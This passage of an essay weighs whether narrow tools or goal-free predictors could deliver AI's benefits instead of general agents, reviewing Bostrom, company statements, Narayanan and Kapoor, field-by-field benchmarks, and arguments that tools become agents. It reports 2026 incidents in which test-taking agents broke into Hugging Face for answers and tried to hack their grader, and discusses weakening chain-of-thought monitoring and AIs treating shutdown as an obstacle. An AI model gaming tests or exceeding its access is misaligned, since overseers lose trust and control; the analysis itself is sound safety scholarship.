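### Bostrom's doubts about tools

Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Branwen quotes at length, that tools might be less safe than they look. He first doubts that specialised software could handle all the tasks in a modern economy. They are so varied that programmers could not write a separate program for each, and many would change before the programmers finished. Software that could learn new tasks for itself would have a great advantage, but Bostrom thinks it would need general intelligence.

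Bostrom also doubts that a sufficiently powerful tool would remain a tool. If a programmer specifies only what counts as a solution, software working on a hard problem may have to plan its own search for one, including what data to gather and how much computing to use. An effective plan might begin with acquiring more computers and removing anyone likely to interrupt. Bostrom concludes that if a tool needs such powerful planning, it would be better to build an agent openly, so that programmers can see which criteria determine what it does.

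The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to their test were searching for a high score and found a plan that nobody had intended. But they were already agents that could run code and reach other computers, so the episode is evidence about powerful search, not about tools turning into agents. A planner with no way to act could have described the break-in but not carried it out.

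Bostrom views oracles more favorably, since people can confine them fairly easily and can sometimes check their answers with little effort. He worries that an oracle's owner might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and use it badly. One precaution he suggests is to build an oracle that refuses to answer when it predicts that answering would be catastrophic. LawZero's guardrail is a more careful version of this idea.

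### The companies' reasons for continuing

Branwen explains why companies would build agents but doesn't argue that they should. The leading companies do argue this, and Amodei makes the fullest case. He writes that if Anthropic didn't build the technology, people would lose its benefits or authoritarian powers would have it instead. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

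Amodei thinks the risk from AI is not fixed but depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will withhold it when something looks wrong. Because many organisations can build powerful AI, he wants a careful one to lead and draw the others toward safer practices. As part of his evidence, he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that after a few such conversations other companies almost always become more interested in those practices. This is an anecdote from an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible. Amodei admits that a company has the most influence when it is ahead, but that being ahead also speeds up everyone else.

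Defence is another reason to build general agents. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's leaders include protection against cyber threats among the benefits that make it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". There is good evidence that AI helps defenders. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI project in which AI found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. They also observe that older models will become cheap enough for most work, but attackers and defenders may always need the best ones.

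This argument is partly circular, because defenders need stronger AI mainly if somebody gives attackers stronger AI. A company that relies on the argument has to show that others would build such systems anyway and that defence requires general agents. Microsoft's specialised cybersecurity model, which beat GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark at a small fraction of the cost, suggests that defence may not always require them.

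Another argument for building general agents is that safety researchers need real systems to study. Amodei says that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently or deceive anyone very well. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a good argument against having paused in 2023 and against going back to the weaker systems of early 2025, but a poor one for building stronger systems soon, because researchers still have much to learn from current models. Amodei himself uses it to argue for slowing down, and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

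### Whether agents are safe enough yet

The companies' statements became more cautious during 2026. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei complained that some prominent voices of 2023 and 2024 had called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. By September he wanted to slow the whole industry. He changed his mind because of faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents also tried to hack the system that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He also says that every leading company should behave as if the incident had happened to it.

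OpenAI also changed its pace of development. In August, it attributed the change to the incident and to early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

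OpenAI has since responded by using several safeguards at once, so that one can fail without disaster. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes isolating models during research, testing their alignment and watching them closely when staff use them, and adding protections against misuse before release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* adds that OpenAI now monitors every internal use in which a model has tools, and concludes that isolated computing environments could not contain highly capable models by themselves.

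One of these layers, chain-of-thought monitoring, may be getting weaker. OpenAI has invested heavily in reading its models' chains of thought for signs of bad intentions. In *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Pachocki as saying that this monitoring is becoming less effective, that AI will not remain a tool, and that cyber defence is the main argument left for scaling it up. Pachocki himself writes that he is "concerned no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, and that OpenAI will hold back further scaling as needed.

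OpenAI also wants developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, calls that an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. Advocates of safe-by-design AI ask for much the same thing, and the companies are building agents without yet having safety cases for them.

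The claim that agents can be safe enough is still mostly a forecast. It has some support, since newer Claude models misbehaved much less often than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replication, but nobody knows whether the improvement will continue as models become more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei tends to assert, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but points out that Anthropic is winning it and is preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. These financial interests are a reason to discount the companies' optimism but also to take their admissions seriously, since a company about to sell shares gains little by warning that agents like its own could take over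 the internet.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also oppose drastic restrictions, but they don't share the companies' expectations. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses and governments to adapt to AI about as slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences.

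Narayanan and Kapoor think talk of superintelligence confuses intelligence with power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors but are far more powerful because of their technology. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people who are using AI. They predict, for example, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. The second prediction is part of why they are confident that people can control AI, because a system that could talk its supervisors into anything would be much harder to supervise.

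Like Branwen, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that requiring a person to approve every action will work. They expect the approval to become a rubber stamp, or a less safe competitor to win. But they regard approving every action as an extreme form of oversight. People can also audit a system before using it, limit its access to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. In a nuclear reactor, for example, narrow automated systems handle whatever has to happen quickly while people control the plant.

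Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute that competition favours the reckless. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a strong safety culture and came out ahead. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This is useful evidence against a simple race to the bottom, though it comes from an industry where everyone can see a crash and regulators can revoke a licence. It also gives little support to building tools instead of agents, because Waymo succeeded with a careful agent, a car that drives itself.

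They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero. One reason is that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible started stealing them, its owners would switch it off long before they let it run a factory. They also expect agents trained to maximise one objective over a long period to prove "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the open world.

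The incidents of 2026 only partly support this view. Testing revealed the bad behaviour, and the known damage was small. But the agents broke into real companies from inside the tests, before anyone had trusted them with important work. Relying on early failures to be harmless is less effective if the tests themselves can do harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose attempts to limit who can build powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. If the limits worked, a few companies would supply everyone, and one flaw could affect every product built on their models, as worms once spread through the world's Windows computers. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. Many of their recommendations would help however AI develops, including early-warning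 systems, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory incident reports. Others would not, such as wide access to powerful models, which they concede could make a superintelligence harder to control if one were possible.

By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues, writing with Rishi Bommasani, were putting more weight on how fast AI is improving. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep growing quickly, and want to measure how close it is to automating AI research. They still think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so they want to find out how to make trials faster. They criticise many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics for treating the technology as all that matters.

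If clinical trials and institutions are what hold medicine back, society loses less by relying on tools instead of agents than Amodei fears. But if capable models will be widely available anyway, refusing to build agents also improves safety less than Aguirre hopes. Hospitals and power companies need better defences in either case. Resilience, however, only works for shocks that a society can recover and learn from, and the people who want to hold off on superhuman agents mostly worry about a shock it couldn't recover from.

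## How much specialised systems can deliver

Society would lose little by doing without general agents if narrow systems can deliver most of what people want from AI, and a great deal if they can't. By late 2026 there is enough evidence to compare narrow and general systems field by field. Narrow systems lead in several sciences where researchers have collected huge sets of measurements, while general models lead in most work that people do by reading, writing and reasoning, including some tasks that specialised systems used to do better.

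### Proteins and weather

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. In a blind test in 2020, its second version typically predicted the position of a protein's backbone to within about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. Two of AlphaFold's makers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, a biochemist who designs proteins that don't exist in nature.

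AlphaFold depended on earlier human work, learning from roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured and published over about fifty years. Biologists still have to find out what each protein does in a living cell, which its shape alone often doesn't reveal.

Design needs even more laboratory work than prediction. In 2023 Baker's group published RFdiffusion, a program that generates proteins meant to attach to a chosen target, such as part of a flu virus. The researchers picked five targets, made fewer than a hundred designs for each, and found that 19% of the designs attached. That was about a hundred times the success rate of their previous method, but they still needed experiments to find out which designs worked.

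Weather agencies now use narrow AI every day. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts among the organisations that run AI models operationally. One recent model, FourCastNet 3, produces a 60-day global forecast in under four minutes, 8 to 60 times faster than earlier approaches. When Google DeepMind published GenCast in 2024, the model was more accurate than the European centre's leading physics-based system on 97% of 1,320 measures.

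Most AI weather models still start from an estimate of the current atmosphere that a conventional system produces from satellite, balloon and ground-station observations. In 2025 Aardvark Weather replaced that step too, so one AI system both processed the observations and issued the forecast. People still have to maintain the instruments and decide when a forecast justifies evacuating a town.

General models have not displaced narrow ones in either field. An agent that runs AlphaFold or a weather model and explains the results is still relying on the narrow system. Small models can also do very well. Stanford HAI reports that GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters, outperformed one with 40 billion. Both are specialised models for biological sequences, so the comparison is better evidence about size than about generality.

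Training a model on a broader range of problems can help even within one science. GPhyT, which learned from simulations of many physical systems, did up to 29 times better than models specialised in one kind of system, and could handle some problems unlike any in its training data. It is still narrow in the sense that matters for safety, because it only simulates physics. Advocates of narrow AI can therefore accept fairly broad models without accepting general ones.

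Stanford HAI observes that the clearest breakthroughs have come in fields with good existing data. This is encouraging for fields that could collect such data, but it also makes AlphaFold's success a poor guide to problems for which nobody has thousands of correct answers.

### Drugs and breast screening

AI has generated many drug candidates, but far fewer have produced clinical results. A 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80% to 90% of drugs AI had helped to discover passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. This was above the industry's historical average. Only about 40% passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works. That is roughly the usual rate, though very few of the drugs had got that far. One plausible explanation is that AI has helped chemists design safer molecules but hasn't yet made researchers much better at choosing which biological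 process to target.

Rentosertib is one of the more promising drugs designed with specialised software. The company Insilico Medicine used one program to choose a protein to block in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and another to design a molecule that blocks it. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20 millilitres. This is clinical evidence that the drug works, but it is weak because fewer than 20 patients received that dose. Chemists still had to make and test the molecules, and doctors had to treat patients and wait for the results, a wait that a general agent would also have faced.

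The evidence is much stronger in breast screening. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Most mammograms then had one radiologist reading them, those with the highest scores had two, and radiologists decided which women to call back.

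Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, although this difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the same trial showed that radiologists had to do 44% fewer readings with AI.

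The trial shows that a narrow tool can improve medical care while doctors still make the decisions. It tested radiologists who used the AI, so it doesn't show how the AI would perform alone. Branwen argued that a person in the loop becomes a burden as AI improves, but for now screening seems to work well with radiologists involved.

### Hard diagnoses

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a general model inside a medical scaffold. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) describes how one language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, the second picks tests that would help tell them apart, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth holds down costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work. After a debate, the panel asks the patient a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

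The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations. Each started with two or three sentences about the patient. A second language model, the gatekeeper, had access to the whole case and released a finding only when the panel asked for it. If the panel ordered a test that was not in the published case, the gatekeeper made up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would have hinted that the panel was on the wrong track. Doctors who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers questioned eight, and agreed that none had given away the diagnosis.

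The 2025 figures make it possible to separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

| System | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, a later OpenAI model, alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in the scaffold, set to save money | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 in the scaffold, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

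Replacing GPT-4o with o3 raised accuracy by 29 percentage points, while putting o3 in the scaffold added one to seven points. The scaffold mainly reduced the number of tests o3 ordered. It improved accuracy more for other models, and the average gain across the models Nori and colleagues tried was 11 points.

Microsoft published updated results in *Science* in October 2026. The system diagnosed 83% of the hard cases correctly, according to *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). General doctors diagnosed 22% correctly unaided and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

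Stronger general models again account for much of the improvement. Сизов's *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026) reports that Microsoft tried models from several companies and got its best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) adds that the scaffold helped only a little in the emergency cases.

These numbers overstate the system's lead over the medical profession. In a hospital, specialists or teams of doctors usually handle cases this hard, but Microsoft compared its system with generalists working alone. Neither the doctors nor the AI could see or examine a patient. Microsoft and the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston have begun a study with real patients, which should be far more informative.

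Microsoft also seems to think that medicine needs more than a scaffold. Microsoft AI says in *Our values in operation* that it is developing an advanced model specifically for healthcare with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, using the clinic's expertise and clinical data. If that model clearly beats the best general ones, it will be important evidence for specialisation in a field where general models have so far done very well.

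### Physics calculations

General models have also become very good at research calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. A leading expert in the right specialty could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but experts in neighbouring specialties would need much longer. Each problem had a definite answer that a computer could check and that was hard to guess.

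One problem concerns a type of black hole in four-dimensional spacetime. To solve it, a physicist would find a paper about a five-dimensional version, adapt its equations and solve them numerically, taking care near points where they are hard to solve. Suvrat Raju, who co-wrote that paper, took about a day. Two of the weaker AI agents found the paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

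Chandra and colleagues gave every agent the tools to write and run code, and tested each one with and without web search.

| Model | Problems solved with web search | Problems solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Each agent attempted the set only once under each condition, so differences of a few problems mean little. With web search, Astra cost about $2.33 per problem on average. The one problem it missed asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other agent solved it either. The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but in each case the expert's solution turned out to contain an error.

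The results without web search matter for safety because the break-ins of summer 2026 depended on an internet connection. Astra solved 46 of these problems without one, apparently because it had memorised much of the physics literature. A physicist could therefore get most of this benefit from a general model that runs code on a sealed computer and returns an answer. Such a system would be far from narrow, since its breadth already exceeds any one physicist's, but it would need little freedom to act.

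The test included no specialised physics system, so it doesn't show that one would have failed. But a narrow system seems unlikely to be able to handle the full range of problems, which runs from fluid flow and biological physics to quantum gravity. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of them.

People still have to decide what is worth calculating. In physics research, someone must first build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into a solvable problem. Chandra and colleagues report that agents asked to propose problems concentrate on details that physicists would consider dull. Agents are also poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard. These are impressions, not measurements, but they fit the fact that autonomous agents have made no notable breakthrough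 in theoretical physics.

### A disputed enzyme

One claim for general agents in biology is still disputed. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. By early October nobody knew what the system did.

Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude. Rodríguez Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought a more likely explanation was that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them.

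Both accounts could be largely true, since two groups that search the same public databases may well find the same thing. The dispute matters here because the announcement is evidence for autonomous agents only if the agents chose where to look. If biologists told them what kind of enzyme to search for, a more limited tool given the same directions might have found it too. The full instructions that people gave the agents would help settle this. The practical value of the discovery depends on what the enzymes do, which laboratory work will show.

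### The mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, shows how quickly general models can catch up with specialists. In 2024 the leading AI entry was a pair of specialised systems from Google DeepMind. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants get nine hours for all six.

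A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached 35 points, enough for gold, with language models that read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contest's time limits. OpenAI described its entry as an experimental general reasoning model. Google's was a version of Gemini Deep Think, also a general model, but with further training on mathematical solutions and some advice on olympiad problems. A specialised system from the start-up Harmonic, which wrote its proofs in Lean, also solved five problems in 2025.

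The news agency AFP reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores in July 2026. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them. It is less clear how general those two systems are, so the shift from specialised to general systems is best documented between 2024 and 2025.

General models probably gained so quickly because mathematics resembles other reasoning they had already practised, and because developers could reward them for correct answers. But the specialised part of the 2024 approach is still useful for checking proofs. A general model can write a proof in Lean, and a small, narrow program can check it. This division of labour is attractive to anyone who worries about trusting a general model.

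### Finance, medicine and law

Companies that build their own specialised models risk being outperformed by general ones, as an early case in finance showed. In 2023 Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. About half of its training text was financial, and it beat open models of similar size on financial tasks. Later that year Xianzhi Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of questions about companies' financial reports. GPT-4, a much stronger model with no special training in finance, got about 76% right, while BloombergGPT had scored 43%.

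In medicine, the top score on exam-style questions has passed between specialised and general models. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had extra medical training, correctly answered 86.5% of a set of questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam. In late 2023, Harsha Nori and other Microsoft researchers got 90.2% from GPT-4 by improving only the prompts. Google then reached 91.1% with a version of its general Gemini model adapted for medicine. By then both companies were starting from general models and differed mainly in how much medical training they added.

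The publisher Thomson Reuters has recently made a stronger case for adding specialised training to a general model. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues describe how they trained Qwen 3.5, an open general model from China, further for law, tax and journalism. The larger Thomson model averaged 78.4% on their legal tests, compared with 73.3% for the original Qwen model and 78.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. When experts compared answers to legal questions, they preferred Thomson's 63% of the time and Opus 4.8's 26% of the time.

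The final training run cost less than $450,000 in computing, although the company estimates that the whole project cost about $40 million. Thomson Reuters ran these tests itself, and Opus 4.8 is no longer Anthropic's best model. Still, specialised training seems to have let a company with a small fraction of a leading developer's resources compete in its own field, at least for a while.

This is better news for businesses than for advocates of narrow AI as a safety measure, because Thomson isn't narrow. It can still write code, do mathematics and work as an agent. Chen and colleagues treat the loss of unrelated abilities as a fault to avoid, and they were pleased when training on professional work improved some of those abilities. Thomson's score on general agent tasks, for example, rose from 85.5% to 89.1%. A company that sells a legal assistant has good reasons to want this, but such a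 system offers almost no protection if the aim is to prevent planning across many domains.

### Making a narrow model

General models are so strong at language and reasoning that developers might try to make narrow models from them. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) investigate when a narrow skill needs broad training, and how to keep that skill afterwards while removing the model's other abilities. They begin by claiming that the most competent systems in any domain are now general. This is a fair description of mathematics and coding, but it goes too far given the record of specialised systems in proteins and weather.

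Their main experiment uses an artificial task. A network receives a string of 64 ones and zeros, along with four switches that each stand for four positions in the string. When one switch is on, the network must determine whether its four positions contain an odd or even number of ones. When all four are on, it must do the same for all 16 positions together. The researchers wanted to know how a network could best learn the 16-position task.

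Of 40 networks trained on a mixture of the four small tasks and the large one, 27 learned the large task within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. Another 40 networks were trained on the large task alone, and none learned it.

The large task is so hard by itself because a network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than guessing, so it gets no signal that it is close. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the small tasks can combine their answers instead of finding all 16 positions at once. For example, if the four groups are odd, even, odd and odd, the total is odd because three of the groups are odd.

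The same effect might help explain why general models are so good at specialised work. A model that reads contracts may first need to learn grammar, arithmetic and something about why people make agreements, and it could be slow to learn these from legal documents alone. But Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and don't know how strong the effect is in practice. They also note that many narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, learn from narrow data without first training on a large part of the internet.

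When broad training is necessary, a developer can try to shrink the resulting model. In distillation, a small new network learns to imitate the large one's outputs on the chosen task. In pruning, the developer deletes parts of the large network and then trains the rest further to recover lost performance.

Michaud and colleagues found that pruning worked better than distillation for making specialised networks. They started with a network that recognised handwritten digits and made smaller ones that recognised only even digits, with a target accuracy of 97%. Pruning reached that target with less data than distillation, and it could produce smaller networks. They also pruned Llama 3.2, a one-billion-parameter language model, to specialise it in predicting Python code. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned model performed better than models made by distillation or trained from scratch,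 though the researchers call this finding tentative.

Making a model smaller doesn't necessarily make it narrower. Deleting random parts of Llama worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least useful for Python, which suggests that its knowledge of Python is spread throughout the network and mixed with its other knowledge. In an artificial task, researchers pruned networks to keep one skill and remove another, but a little more training often restored part of the removed skill. An extra training step that pushed the network to use fewer neurons solved this problem in these networks.

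The experiments did not test whether the pruned language model had lost abilities outside Python, which is the crucial question for safety. A small coding assistant that can still explain how to make a nerve agent would be cheaper to run but no safer in that respect. The results therefore support pruning as a way to save computing, but they do not show whether it can reliably remove dangerous abilities from a useful model.

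Michaud and colleagues think the long-term prospects of narrow AI depend on what makes a model general. If a general model is mostly a collection of many separate skills, developers should be able to copy out the ones they want. If it uses a single method of reasoning for everything, a narrow model may need that method to perform as well, and would then keep much of the generality too.

### Which benefits have needed general models

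Benefits that have required a general model have not necessarily required an autonomous one. A doctor could read MAI-DxO's suggestions and order the tests themselves, and Astra could do nearly all its physics without internet access. These results weaken the case for allowing only narrow AI, but they do much less to weaken the case for allowing general tools as well. They provide little evidence about LawZero's predictor, because every general model in these comparisons was trained in the ordinary way, and nobody has shown that a predictor with no goals could do as well.

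| Benefit | Systems that have delivered it | What people still do or still need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting protein shapes | Narrow | Find out what the proteins do in living cells |
| Weather forecasts | Narrow | Run the instruments and decide on warnings |
| Finding more breast cancers at screening | Narrow, with radiologists | Read the scans and decide whom to call back |
| Designing new proteins | Narrow | Make the designs and discard the many that fail |
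| Research calculations across physics | General only, so far | Choose the theory and the question |
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | General only, with a narrow proof checker | Confirm that the formal statement is the right one |
| Diagnosing very hard cases | General only, so far, and only in simulations | Show that it helps real patients |
| Expert legal and tax work | General, sometimes with specialised training | Check that the results hold outside the company's own tests |
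| New medicines that work | Unclear: narrow systems have promising early results | Complete large trials |
| Discovering new biological systems | Unclear: the main claim for general agents is in dispute | Establish who guided the search and what the enzymes do |
| Narrow versions of general models | Unclear: pruning saves computing | Show that the unwanted abilities are gone |

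## Whether a system without goals stays that way in use

A model that only answers questions could provide many of the benefits that have so far required a general model. But people want answers so that they can act on them, and a program can act on them too. Even if LawZero manages to train a Predictor without goals, somebody may use it in a system that has them.

### Three actions and a loop

Suppose a warehouse is behind on its orders, and its managers want no order to be more than two days old on Friday. They write this goal into a scaffold, which uses a predictor to estimate how likely each of three actions is to achieve it. The figures are made up.

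| Action | Chance that no order is more than two days old | Chance of the same result with no order cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Hire five temporary packers | 55% | 54% |
| Pay the staff to work overtime | 70% | 68% |
| Cancel every order that gets too old | 98% | 0% |

The scaffold picks the action with the highest chance of achieving the goal and cancels the orders. The predictor may have been right about all three actions. The mistake was in the goal, where the managers forgot to mention the customers. If they add a rule against canceling orders, the scaffold uses the right-hand column and pays for overtime.

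The next morning two packers call in sick. The scaffold queries the predictor again. The predicted chance that overtime will work has dropped to 40%, so the scaffold hires temporary packers instead. Because it will keep adjusting its plan this way until Friday, the scaffold and the predictor together are an agent.

The predictor's weights haven't changed. If it is built like LawZero's, it also keeps no memory between queries, so any record the system has of Monday is in the scaffold's notes. The managers could reverse the goal and ask for as many late orders as possible, and the predictor would be just as accurate.

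Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be agentic even when its Predictor is not. They also describe a statistical sign of intention: the system reliably produces an outcome that behaviour not aimed at it would almost never produce. By that test, the warehouse system has an intention, but the Predictor alone does not. Their design is meant to keep the intention in code that people can read.

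### When the best plan is to build an agent

The managers could also ask for the best possible plan instead of offering three choices. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. A good plan uses everything its user controls, and the most powerful thing the user controls may be the AI itself. In the warehouse, the plan "let this program run staffing and deliveries until Friday" might have a 95% chance of succeeding without any cancelled orders. This option looks better as the AI becomes more capable.

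A less explicit plan might create an agent as a side effect, or lead the managers to consult the AI so often and follow its advice so closely that they do little more than carry out its decisions.

A tool can recommend a plan without being motivated to see it carried out, so Armstrong goes too far in concluding that a tool without a hint of agency is still "motivated" to have people make it an agent. A route planner can recommend the motorway without wanting anyone to drive on it, and a predictor can give a plan a 95% chance without caring whether the managers adopt it. When one commenter suggested that a tool would be safe if told to finish a limited task and stop, Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still be to turn it into an agent.

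A system can recommend a plan without wanting anything, but the danger Armstrong describes requires only that somebody accept an attractive plan. LawZero's Predictor has some protection because it scores statements and does not search for plans, so the scaffold or another model would have to propose the dangerous plan. The scaffold could also use the Predictor to estimate how likely each plan is to hand control to a program, and discard plans whose probability is above some limit.

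Gradual change is harder to guard against. Another commenter asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more like an agent when each small step seems like a good idea. Developers took many such steps on the way from chatbots to coding agents, and no check on individual plans would have caught them. Armstrong admits that the argument only clearly works in toy cases, and that it is an open question how far it applies to real systems.

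### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) made a broader argument in November 2023. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* claims that being good at long tasks is more or less the same as "wanting" things. "Wanting" here means only that a system behaves in a certain way, steering towards an outcome whatever gets in its way. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to say so of one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, whatever was happening inside it.

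Long projects bring many surprises, and a system that changed direction at each one would rarely finish. People can't avoid these surprises by asking an oracle for a complete plan in advance. If each day can bring any of ten surprises, a plan that covers every case needs 100,000 branches for a five-day week and 10³⁰ for a 30-day month. People therefore have to keep consulting the oracle during the project, which makes it part of a loop like the one in the warehouse, though a person can still decide what to do with each answer.

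Soares adds that a system may steer towards a different outcome from the one its developers trained it for. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people came to want good meals and admiring friends, and then invented birth control. An AI that became very good at overcoming obstacles might similarly pursue something nobody asked for, in which case it would treat anyone who tried to switch it off as another obstacle.

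The first claim is nearly true by definition, as Soares more or less admits, and the warehouse system fits it. Critics replied that arguments for catastrophe need a stronger kind of wanting, one that people can't see or change. The warehouse system stops "wanting" prompt deliveries once somebody edits a sentence. If developers instead trained a model directly on the results of six-month projects, whatever it learned to pursue would be in its weights and harder to edit. Soares's second claim is a serious worry about such a system.

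Agents can now do much longer tasks than they could in 2023, and they work around obstacles. The Claude models that entered other organisations' systems in 2026 kept working on their tests, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the task. This evidence fits the first claim well but gives little support to the second.

Even if Soares is right, disaster doesn't necessarily follow. A reviewer of Soares's essay pointed out that an AI might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override its other aims. Developers might find a way to train an AI to be persistent without making it resist people, or they could keep people in the loop rather than build systems that finish long projects alone. The reviewer saw many difficulties with all three possibilities.

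### Goal agnosticism

In a *FAQ* on "goal agnosticism", a researcher who writes as porby proposes two conditions for a safe component. The system must have no unconditional preferences about the outside world, so that any preference it displays depends on its input. Randomly sampling its behaviour must also have a negligible chance of producing a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction.

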